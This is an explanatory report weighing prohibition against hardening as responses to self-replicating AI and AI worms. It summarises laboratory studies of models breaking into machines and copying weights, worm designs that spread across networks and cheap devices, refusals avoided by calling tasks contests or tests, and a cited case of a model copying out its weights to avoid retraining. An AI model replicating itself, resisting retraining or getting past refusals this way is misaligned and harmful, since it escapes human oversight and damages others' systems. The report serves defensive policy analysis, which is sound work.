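# Prohibition versus defensive hardening as strategies against replicating AI

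## What replicating AI is and the two ways proposed to stop it

A replicating AI is a system that can set up a working copy of itself, or of another model acting for it, on other machines without human help. An AI worm is a replicating AI that spreads by breaking into those machines, choosing its method for each target. The name comes from the self-copying programs that have troubled computer networks since the 1980s. Researchers have built AI worms in the laboratory. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes one prototype, which learns as it spreads, for a general audience.

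There are two main strategies proposed for dealing with such systems. Prohibition means forbidding people to build, release or spread replicating software or AI, and punishing those who do. Hardening means making systems harder to infect and quicker to recover, whoever the attacker is. A government can pursue both at once, and most do to some degree, but the two strategies act on different things and fail in different ways.

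### Worms, exploits and patches

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) also apply the term to early email worms that spread only when a recipient opened an attachment.

To enter a new machine, a worm needs a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets an outsider do what they should not be able to do. Somebody must then turn the flaw into an exploit, a working method of using it to get in. Finding flaws and writing exploits take different skills, and exploits vary enormously in power. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploits" for those that need no action by the victim, let the attacker run any code remotely with at least an administrator's privileges, and work against software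 on more than 10 million systems. They think making one is much harder than any other part of building a destructive worm, including making the payload, which does the intended damage once the worm is inside, for instance by encrypting the victim's files.

A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability, and a zero-day is a vulnerability for which no patch exists yet. The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given machine, which remains exposed until then. The patch itself can make this period more dangerous, because attackers can learn from it where the vulnerability is. GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, described a "race" between intruders and the people who maintain the machines, and gave an example. In October 1988 the University of California, Berkeley, sent out a patch for a file-transfer program. Over the next two months,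 intruders used the vulnerability it fixed to enter computers at the Mitre Corporation and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Mitre had patched many of its machines, but not the one the intruders found. Livermore had patched its Berkeley systems and was still waiting for another vendor to supply a patch for the rest.

### What an AI needs in order to copy itself

An ordinary worm is a small program that can usually run on any machine it can infect, but an AI model often cannot. A trained model consists of its weights, a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model. To replicate, an AI therefore has to copy its weights onto a new machine with hardware able to run them.

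Both requirements are substantial. One model tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has weights of about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100s, data-centre processors that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. A smaller model they tested needed only one processor of an older type, at $1 to $2 an hour. The copy also needs software to serve the model and a "harness", the program through which the model issues commands. Few internet-facing servers have suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding ones that are both reachable and exploitable. They expect this to become easier as capable models shrink and more machines have such processors. In October 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned that small models could clone themselves onto smart televisions and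 household appliances, as CBS News reported in *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

Some models' weights are harder to obtain than others. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot switch it off or monitor its use. A closed model stays on its developer's servers and would have to steal its own weights before it could copy itself. It can more easily install a different model whose weights are open. Four of the six closed models that Air and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 and three versions of Claude Opus, did this in at least some runs, breaking into a target and setting up a working open-weight model there. A definition of replicating AI that covered only exact self-copies would exclude these cases.

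Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. It describes an AI that can, on its own, make money, use money or other resources to obtain computing power, install its weights on new systems and improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another. They left the theft of weights out of the definition so that it would apply even where the weights had already leaked. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), does include obtaining the weights, as well as deploying onto new machines and acquiring money or computing power.

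An AI worm can skip part of this list because it takes its computing power from the machines it infects, so it doesn't need to earn money or pay for hardware. An AI that rents its hardware needs money and an account with a cloud provider, but it does not have to break into anything, so patches do not stop it. Compute access controls might stop it. These are checks on who may use the hardware that runs AI, along with the means to cut users off.

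### Deliberate release and self-directed copying

People arguing about replicating AI often conflate two cases. In one, a person releases an AI worm on purpose, and in the other, an AI agent copies itself on its own initiative.

In the first case, criminals and state-backed groups would use replicating AI much as they already use other malware. A worm that can find its own way through an unfamiliar network could help them collect intelligence, for example, or keep a foothold in a system while its owners try to clean it. They would also have little trouble obtaining the parts, since every model that copied its own weights in the tests by Air and colleagues is free to download.

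The second case is the one that worries researchers who study loss of control over AI. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes self-replication as an essential step in that scenario, since it turns a single AI into many. Once copies run on many machines, shutting down one of them achieves little. But this case also requires the AI to have the propensity to copy itself, not just the capability, and the evidence for propensity is thinner. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in a control condition. The experimenters had built the situation to provoke such behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of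 how often it would arise unprompted. Air and colleagues also report that the UK institute behind RepliBench had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations by the end of 2025, although success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

The distinction matters for policy because the threat of prison may deter a person from releasing a worm but cannot deter software. When an AI replicates without a person releasing it, the law has to target the developer or operator, who may not have intended it to replicate. Patching a server blocks a break-in whether a person or an AI started it.

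### A formula for expected harm

A simple product makes the difference between the strategies easier to see:

*expected yearly harm = releases per year × chance that a release takes off × damage if it does*

A release can take off only if its reproduction number, the average number of other machines that each infected machine infects, is above one; otherwise it dies out. Prohibition tries to reduce the number of releases, while hardening tries to reduce the expected damage per release.

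| Measure | Strategy | Factor it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for releasing worms | Prohibition | Releases per year |
| Bans on building or publishing models that can replicate | Prohibition | Releases per year |
| Finding and patching vulnerabilities | Hardening | Chance of taking off |
| Early access to powerful AI for defenders | Hardening | Chance of taking off |
| Dividing networks so that one infected machine reaches few others | Hardening | Chance of taking off, and damage |
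| Compute access controls | Hardening | Chance of taking off, and damage |
| Backups and emergency response teams | Hardening | Damage |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that replicating AI is released ten times a year, that one release in ten spreads widely, and that each one that does costs $2 billion. Expected harm is then $2 billion a year. A ban that prevents nine of the ten releases brings it down to $200 million. Hardening that cuts the chance of wide spread from one in ten to one in a hundred achieves the same reduction. The choice between them therefore depends on how far each measure can lower its factor in practice, how much that would cost, and what happens when the measure fails. If the ban misses one determined group, that group's worm will reach machines that are as vulnerable as they were before the ban.

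Halstead and Righetti use a similar formula. They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and for each class multiply the probability that it is able to launch a destructive worm in a given year by the probability that it is willing to. If *p* is the result for each class, the chance of at least one attack is one minus the product of all the (1 − *p*) terms. Multiplying this chance by the damage gives the expected harm. For example, a 20% chance of an attack that does $10 billion in damage gives an expected harm of $2 billion. They count only the first large attack in a year, because it could make a second less likely by prompting better security or more likely by inspiring imitators.

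Their version also shows that the factors are not independent. Penalties reduce people's willingness to release replicating AI. Hardening reduces the damage per release, but it also reduces capability, since a hobbyist who could have written a worm for a badly defended network may be unable to write one for a well-defended network. Some of the benefit of hardening may therefore appear as fewer releases, which are easy to mistake for an effect of the law.

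### The Morris worm

The Morris worm of 1988 was the first to draw both responses. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it on 2 November to demonstrate how weak network security was, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). It had four ways into a computer: a flaw in a mail program, a flaw in a program for looking up other users, password guessing, and a feature that let users of one machine onto another without a password. Morris designed the worm to skip machines that already held a copy. Fearing that administrators would fake the presence of a copy to keep the worm out, he also made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and computers across the country slowed or crashed. Press accounts put the infections at about 6,000, on a network of some 60,000 computers. GAO also reported a Harvard researcher's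 estimate of 1,000 to 3,000, with losses between $100,000 and $10 million. Berkeley programmers posted patches within two days. By mid-November the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which DARPA (1988) said would coordinate experts in an emergency and serve as a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. In May 1990 a judge sentenced Morris, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Prosecutors had asked for five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, the Roanoke Times (1990) reported.

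Each response had a weakness that recurs in the AI debate. Morris had not meant to crash anything, and on appeal he argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause harm. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that intentional access without authorisation was enough. The law could therefore punish a careless release, but it is less clear that it can deter one, because someone who does not expect to do damage has less reason to fear the penalty. CERT could recommend measures but had no authority to impose them. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two flaws.

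### The case for hardening, and two objections

The case for hardening draws on the later history of worms. By Halstead and Righetti's count, individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005 that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems, even though the law used to convict Morris dated from 1986. Better security then made such attacks much harder, and the recent major ones have come from states. Advocates infer that there were always people willing to release worms but that machines became harder to infect, and they expect the same approach to work against replicating AI.

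One objection to relying on patches is that people take days or weeks to write, test and install them, while an AI worm could look for a new weakness on every machine it reaches and spread before anyone responds. Page (2026) expressed this worry in the headline *You can't patch your way out of it*, although not all the experts in the article saw cause for panic. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and contrasted this with the median of ten days a company takes to detect an intrusion.

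The other objection is that hardening may work only if defenders get powerful AI before attackers do, because a model that helps defenders find and fix a flaw can also help attackers find and exploit it. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters about one such head start, in which vetted defenders would have unrestricted use of a model for four months before its weights were openly released. The median respondent in each group expected this to reduce the risk. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, and some argued that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit.

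## How AI copies itself between machines, and how fast the copies multiply

Whether an AI worm could spread before people respond depends on how reliably an AI can copy itself and how long each copy takes. For every new machine, a replicating AI has to complete five steps. It must find a machine it can reach, get in, obtain enough rights to install software, move its weights across or download them, and start the copy. A failure at any step ends the attempt, so the chance of a complete copy is the product of five chances, each given that the earlier steps succeeded:

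*chance of a copy = find × get in × obtain rights × move weights × start*

Each step consists of many smaller actions, and small error rates compound. A model that gets each of 20 actions right 95% of the time completes all 20 in about 36% of attempts. At 99% per action, it completes them in about 82%. A slight improvement at single actions can therefore greatly increase success on the whole task from one generation of models to the next.

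### From separate steps to a complete copy

Early tests examined the steps separately or left some out. RepliBench, the AISI test set, had 86 tasks in 20 families. Its designers tested five leading models and judged that none posed a credible replication threat, although the models succeeded on many components. One of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families.

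Pan, Dai and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the copying steps together but gave the AI direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in. Air and colleagues report that in these tests an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) and a simple harness copied itself in 70% of attempts. A freely available model could thus already move its weights and start the copy in 2025.

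Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade added the break-in. They set up two isolated software compartments that behaved like separate machines. One ran the AI agent, and the other ran a web application with one planted flaw and had hardware that could run a model. A prompt told the agent to break in, obtain login details and install a complete working copy, and nobody helped it after that. The team counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests.

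| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
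| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters (open) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion (open) | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion (open) | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion (open) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Palisade's highlighted rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. That is reasonable for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. For closed models, the rate across all runs may be fairer, although refusals were inconsistent and the researchers could often avoid them by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety test. The samples are also small. Sixteen successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 47%.

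The 81% for Opus 4.6 may not hold beyond the first generation of copies. The closed models installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model rather than themselves, so any further copying would depend on Qwen, which scored 19% on the same task. After the first generation, an outbreak that began with a strong closed model would spread only as well as the open-weight model it had installed, unless the copies could still call on the original.

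Breaking into these targets was no longer the hard part. Opus 4 obtained full administrator's rights in all 36 runs but moved the weights in only 8, and 2 of those produced a working copy. Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs and produced 6 working copies. Opus 4.6 moved them in 35 of 36 and produced 29. Many runs with open-weight models also failed after the break-in, typically because a transfer timed out or the agent filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). Better harnesses could fix both problems even if the models did not improve.

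Outside experts disagreed about how alarming this was, but one of them, Casanova-Mazet, called the trajectory "genuinely new" in Live Science's article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The newest closed model in the table came out in March 2026, so later models could probably achieve higher rates on the same targets.

An outbreak also requires copies that can copy themselves. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine after a successful run and launched the next attack from there. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. The weights stayed the same but the target at each hop had a different flaw, so the decline does not show that copies get worse with each generation.

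The team then rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave a single prompt to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on one of them. The model broke into the second machine, copied itself there and passed on the prompt, and its copies did the same until they reached the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. This one chain shows that unaided replication over several hops is possible, but it doesn't show that it is common. If the model's 33% success rate held at every hop and each copy had one try, only about one chain in 27 would reach the fourth machine.

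### Spread through a whole network

The Palisade agents had their target's address, but a worm in an unfamiliar network has to find targets and work out which of them it can enter. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a worm could do this on an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and smaller internet-connected devices. They planted common real-world weaknesses on each machine. In each of 15 runs, they started the worm on one host and let it run for seven days without help.

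On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated rights on 23.1 machines and placed copies of itself on 20.4, about 62% of the network. The longest line of descent ran to seven generations, and the average was 5.1. The worm also read published advisories while it ran, which let it exploit three vulnerabilities made public after its model's training had ended. This is relevant to how quickly machines are patched.

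Once inside a machine, this worm copied itself 88% of the time (20.4 out of 23.1). Apart from Opus 4.6, the Palisade agents did much worse at that stage, probably in large part because the worm was designed differently. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models), it installed the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the attack program, which sent its queries to a model on an infected GPU machine. This meant that a device far too small to run a language model could still carry a copy and attack others. Cleaning the GPU machines would leave the rest with no model to direct them, but no single machine is essential once several hold the model.

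The model ran on one GPU. Earlier evaluators had dismissed models of that size as too weak for this work because they lose track of long tasks and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues argue that small models mainly lack knowledge, and that their judgement is already good enough. Their harness divided an attack into phases, recorded discoveries and gave the model technical reference material when needed. If they are right, tests that pair a small model with a simple harness will underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

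The researchers ran the worm on a laboratory network, where they had deliberately made the machines vulnerable, and they did not try to hide it. For these reasons, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the results stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. It adds that patching, isolating machines and dividing the network would still block the worm's paths.

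### Cheap home devices

Both experiments so far needed at least one data-centre GPU. Zhou and Freeman, who work on the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous behaviour, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) whether a worm could work without one. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, with 4 gigabytes of memory per box, and split Google's 26-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 among them. No single box could hold the model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word).

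At that speed the 15 boxes produce about 34,000 tokens a day. An agent that has to examine a machine, try several ways in and then set up a model could easily use that many on one target. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that the researchers expect each copy to take a day or more and the number of infected devices to double over a period of days.

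In a separate experiment on spread, researchers set up eight cloud machines behind a firewall to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to each one and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

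Two further results suggest that small models are not far behind. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. And when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Zhou and Freeman offer what they call a rough estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate.

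In a small home experiment, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) tested a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap circuit board with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, over 30 times as fast as the TV boxes, and passed six of eight checks. But when asked to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it issued the command. The version with 4 billion parameters did not fit in the board's spare memory. Saxton was not testing replication, but a model that makes such errors in short tasks is unlikely to complete a long chain of steps. For now, models that run quickly on one cheap device are too unreliable to replicate, and those that might manage it are slow or need many devices.

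The number of infected devices is also a poor guide to the computing power an attacker gains. Ordinary malware built Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. Stanciuc reports that together they would have had about the power of 40 H100 chips, or one chip for every 50,000 devices. That is little by data-centre standards, but no check on data-centre hardware would cover it.

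### How realistic the targets were

Critics mainly object that the machines were easy to enter and that nobody was watching them. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared Palisade's targets to "soft jelly", in a remark reprinted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

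The experiments differ in how much the researchers did for the AI:

| Step | Pan and colleagues | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a machine | Researchers | Researchers, who gave its address | AI | AI |
| Get in and obtain rights | Researchers | AI, through one planted flaw | AI, through common planted weaknesses | Researchers, who left a port open |
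| Move or download weights | AI | AI | AI, onto machines with GPUs | AI |
| Start the copy | AI | AI | AI | AI, under a model on a separate server |

Air and colleagues concede much of the criticism. Their targets had no web firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection, and they stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. They reply that hacking ability is advancing independently and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. This is a fair defence of their findings about copying, but the overall success rates are still poor forecasts because they depend on multiplying the chances of success at each step. If a well-defended server cut the chance of getting in by a factor of ten, an overall rate of 81% would fall to about 8%.

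Zhou and Freeman likewise acknowledge that the open port makes their results an upper bound, and write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's objections are not equally strong. The researchers told the programs to spread, which matters if the worry is an AI that copies itself on its own initiative, but a criminal who releases a worm will also tell it to spread. The open port is less artificial than it looks, given that ordinary malware got into two million devices of this class. A more serious limitation is that none of the emulated devices could hold the model in charge of the worm, so that model worked from another server and the worm could not have survived on the eight machines alone. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) lists the need for a separate server among the limitations the researchers themselves state.

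Guan and colleagues come closest to a full test, since their worm found its own targets and ran on hardware it had taken over. They left out anything that would help it hide, so a real attacker's worm might hide better. In a real attack, people would also notice infected machines and disconnect them, and these experiments don't measure how much that would slow the spread.

### Exponential growth and where it ends

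An outbreak grows exponentially while each infected machine keeps infecting others at a steady rate. If *N*₀ machines carry the worm at the start and *T* is the doubling time, the number after a time *t* is

*N(t) = N*₀ *× 2^(t/T)*

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded payment, is a useful benchmark. It infected about 230,000 computers in May 2017, with an estimated doubling time of 1.2 hours. Suppose a similar worm has infected 230,000 machines and 400 million are vulnerable to it. It would have to double about 10.8 times to reach them all. That would take about 13 hours at WannaCry's pace, or about 32 days if each doubling took three days, as it might on home devices.

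Exponential growth slows as an outbreak proceeds, because more of the machines a worm tries are already infected. The usual model multiplies the growth rate by the share of vulnerable machines that are still uninfected, which gives an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then flattens as the worm runs out of targets. In the example, the worm would reach half of the 400 million machines after about 13 hours and 99% after about 21. With a doubling time of three days, it would reach those points after 32 and 52 days.

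Defenders have the most to gain by acting early. If growth is still exponential, stopping the slower worm ten days sooner would prevent about nine-tenths of the infections to that point. But an outbreak is also easiest to miss early on. A worm that starts on one machine and doubles its infections every three days needs about 30 days to reach 1,000 machines, and another 30 to reach a million.

### The reproduction number and the containment threshold

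The doubling time describes how fast an outbreak grows, but an outbreak grows only if its reproduction number, *R*, is above one. At the start of an outbreak, *R* is the number of copying attempts an infected machine makes before somebody cleans it, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The larger Qwen model had a 9% success rate on its second hop. At that rate, a copy needs 12 attempts to bring *R* above one. It needs four at a 33% success rate and two at 81%.

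Twelve attempts at 54 minutes each would take about 11 hours, so a low success rate does not prevent an outbreak if suitable machines are plentiful and infected ones go unnoticed for days. Even if better defences cut the 9% success rate by a factor of ten, a copy could make the 114 attempts it would then need in just over four days. In practice, a worm might run out of reachable machines with the right hardware long before that, and every failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice it.

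Now suppose that a share *v* of machines is immune, meaning that the worm cannot infect them. If the worm picks its targets at random, that share of its attempts fails, and the reproduction number falls from *R* to *R* × (1 − *v*). This is below one when

*v > 1 − 1/R*

The containment threshold is the share of machines that must be immune to stop an outbreak. Epidemiologists use the same threshold to work out how many people to vaccinate. If each infected machine would otherwise infect two others (an *R* of 2), making more than half of all machines immune stops the outbreak. With an *R* of 5 the threshold is 80%, and with an *R* of 20 it is 95%. Some machines can remain vulnerable because there are too few infected machines around them to keep the outbreak going.

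To apply the threshold to a worm, one can estimate *R* from its doubling time. In the standard epidemic model, if machines stay infected for an average time *D*, then in the early phase

*R = 1 + 0.69 × D/T*

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Take ten days for *D*, the median time companies need to detect an intrusion. A worm that doubles every 1.2 hours then has an *R* of about 140, and more than 99% of machines would have to be immune to contain it. A worm that doubles every three days has an *R* of about 3.3, and 70% would be enough.

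Cleaning infected machines quickly makes a similar difference. If each worm's infection rate stays constant, defenders can stop the slower one by cleaning machines within three days on average. To stop the faster one, they would have to do it within about 1.7 hours, which is unrealistic by hand. A worm's speed therefore determines which kinds of hardening can work against it. Incident response, a serious defence against a worm that doubles over days, is almost useless against one that doubles in an hour.

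This conclusion is weaker for home devices, since hardly anyone checks a television for malware. If a device stays infected for six months, a worm that doubles every three days has an *R* of about 43, and the threshold rises to 98%. A slow worm might then persist for a long time even if it never spread explosively. The Anthropic researchers recommend hardening systems but also say that people should "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

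A machine with the right patch was immune to WannaCry, but an AI worm that chooses its method for each target may find another way in. A machine is immune to such a worm only if it has no weakness that the worm can find and use in the time it spends on that target. The immune share is therefore smaller than the share with any particular patch, and it can shrink during an outbreak if the worm gets information about new vulnerabilities. The formula also assumes random contact between machines, but real networks have clusters and barriers, so a worm may spread widely in one company while hardly reaching the next.

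### Why AI worms have been slower, and what could change that

Palisade's chain took 54 minutes a hop, counting only successful attempts against targets the researchers had supplied. That would match WannaCry's speed, but if two attempts in three fail and take equally long, a copy appears every 2.7 hours, before counting any time to find a target. Guan and colleagues' results include the time spent finding targets. Their worm spread from one machine to about 21 in seven days, which is 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours on average. The early rate may have been faster, since a worm soon runs short of new targets in a network of 33, but it was probably still many times slower than WannaCry's.

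AI spreads more slowly than an ordinary worm partly because it has far more data to copy. A worm is small enough to copy almost instantly. The larger Qwen model is 119 gigabytes, which takes 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, a common speed in data centres, and about 13 hours on a home line that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Such transfers are also conspicuous because home devices do not normally send each other large files, and Stanciuc notes that internet providers could detect them.

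The model's reasoning also slows the spread. WannaCry tried the same exploit on every machine without needing to examine the machine first. A language model has to study each target, choose a method, read the result and often try again, and generating the text for each step takes time. If many infected machines share one GPU, they may have to queue for it.

Smaller models would reduce both delays. Saxton's was a 768-megabyte file, which would take about five minutes to send over the same home line. A worm can also spread without carrying the weights. Guan and colleagues' design already does this for weaker machines, and some agents in the Palisade tests chose on their own to download the model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, when they could have copied it from the machine they were on. Downloading can be faster, but the website's operator could block it.

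A bigger change would come from reusing what one copy has learned. The notes that raised success from 45% to 84% in Anthropic's set-up task are a simple example. A more dangerous version would use AI to find one powerful exploit and build it into a small conventional worm that needs no model to spread. None of these experiments tried this, but such a worm could in principle match WannaCry's speed. As with WannaCry, a single patch could stop it everywhere, unless AI models kept supplying it with new exploits.

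## What criminal penalties did and did not do about computer worms

Criminal penalties aim to reduce the number of worms that people release. In the usual account of deterrence, a person weighs what they hope to gain from a crime against the penalty they expect:

*expected penalty = chance of conviction × severity of the punishment*

The law deters worm authors if the expected penalty outweighs the gain. Even a long sentence deters little when conviction is unlikely: a 1% chance of five years in prison is an expected sentence of about 18 days. Deterrence depends on the offender's own estimate of that chance, which may be lower than the real one. Some worm authors wanted to hurt an enemy or show off their skill rather than make money, and it is hard to say what penalty would outweigh that.

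### Why worms are hard to deter

The chance of conviction is low partly because worm authors are often anonymous. By the time anyone notices an outbreak, most of the attacks are coming from victims' machines. Halstead and Righetti reviewed 17 major worms and could not say what kind of attacker had released four of them, and they could only guess for five more. Rewards do not always help. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of whoever released Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, and KrebsOnSecurity reported in June 2011 that the offer was still open.

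Police who identify a worm's author may be unable to arrest them. In PBS's *Book Chronicles Fight to Save Web From Sophisticated Computer Worm*, Mark Bowden, a journalist who wrote a book about Conficker, pointed out that there is no global police force and that laws differ from place to place. In 2000 the Philippines, where the ILOVEYOU worm's author lived, had no law against releasing malware. Russia has such laws but rarely prosecutes cybercriminals. It did arrest members of DarkSide after the group's attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident, but that attack did not involve a worm.

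Worm authors may also misjudge how far their worms will spread, as Morris did, and so underestimate the penalty they face. The man who released the Melissa worm in 1999 said the damage was an accident, although Halstead and Righetti are unsure whether to believe him.

A conviction may stop an offender from releasing another worm and may warn others, but an arrest comes too late to prevent the damage that led to it. SQL Slammer, released in 2003, infected 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Melissa's author admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million in damage, far more than most people could repay.

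### Major worms from 1998 to 2023

Halstead and Righetti adapted the best available list of major worms from *Perception Shapes Reality* (2024) by Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance. Each event on the list affected a significant number of companies and, according to a public source, caused more than $800 million in damage. Of the 21 events, 17 were worms.

| Period | Major worms | Who released them | Clearly for money |
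|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 13 | Individuals (3, and probably 5 more), a hacker group (1), unknown (4) | 1 |
| 2005–2009 | 2 | Organised criminals | 2 |
| 2010–2023 | 2 | States | 1 |

Major worms fell from about two a year to about one every five years. The two after 2009, both in 2017, were WannaCry, which North Korea released, and NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine.

The damage figures behind the list are poor. Many come from popular articles that give no method, and Halstead and Righetti regard the largest as substantial overestimates. They accept the downward trend because they found no reason to think that the exaggeration had changed over time. But an updated version of the list, in Johansmeyer (2026), gives a reason to suspect that it did. *Rewriting History* relies solely on mi2g for eight events. Critics accused this security firm, which produced its estimates about twenty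 years ago, of spreading fear. If mi2g inflated its figures, it inflated those for the early wave in particular, and some early worms may not belong on the list. Mimail, for example, is listed with a loss of $8.9 billion and about 21,000 infected machines, or over $400,000 per machine.

Infection counts are better evidence, and they also suggest a decline. Six of the worms released by 2004 infected more than a million machines each, with ILOVEYOU reaching about 50 million. Conficker infected about 10 million and was the last worm on the list to pass a million. WannaCry and NotPetya together infected about 900,000.

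All the early worms appeared after the United States had made unauthorised access to computers a crime, so the law did not prevent them. It may still have reduced their number, but nobody can count the worms that people decided not to release. The law was in force both before and after 2004, so it cannot by itself explain why the number of worms fell.

### Explanations for the decline

Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline to better security. Most early worms spread by email, and a filter Microsoft introduced in 2003 was stopping more than 90% of spam by 2004. Microsoft also reformed how it distributed patches. Worms also took more work to write. ILOVEYOU took an estimated two weeks of one person's work, and Sasser, released in 2004, about two months. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each required at least a year of work at a state's level of skill. Some of this increase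 may reflect more ambitious designs, but two weeks' work would probably not have been enough to write a major worm in 2017.

The events of 2017 support their view up to a point. In April of that year, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published powerful exploits it had taken from the US National Security Agency. Within months, WannaCry and NotPetya had both used them, becoming the first new major worms in more than eight years. This suggests that the main obstacle had been the lack of a good enough exploit. But anyone could download the exploits for free, and both major worms came from states. If thousands of individuals had been waiting for the means, at least one might have been expected to release a major worm too. Perhaps they lacked other skills or ran out of time, since a patch was already available and WannaCry gave everyone a reason to install it. Or perhaps fewer individuals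 were willing by 2017 than in 2001.

One possible explanation for the decline in worms is that police got better at catching the people who wrote them. If so, worms should have kept coming from countries that rarely prosecute worm writers. For a few years they did. The only two major worms between 2005 and 2009 were Storm Worm, from a Russian crime group, and Conficker, which most experts attribute to Ukrainians. However, these groups were also skilled enough that they could still succeed after security had improved. Major criminal worms then stopped coming from these countries too, even though Russia continued to tolerate cybercriminals. Enforcement is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the decline.

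Another possibility is that criminals moved on to quieter and more profitable attacks. Johansmeyer's updated list supports this. Of its seven events after 2008, only two were worms, four were criminal extortion, and one was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. The list probably understates the shift because it leaves out attacks on single companies, such as the $1.4 billion breach at the credit agency Equifax, as Johansmeyer explains in The Loop's *Surprising stats*. It also misses networks of hijacked devices that never cause a large, visible loss. Kimwolf, with two million devices, would not qualify on size alone.

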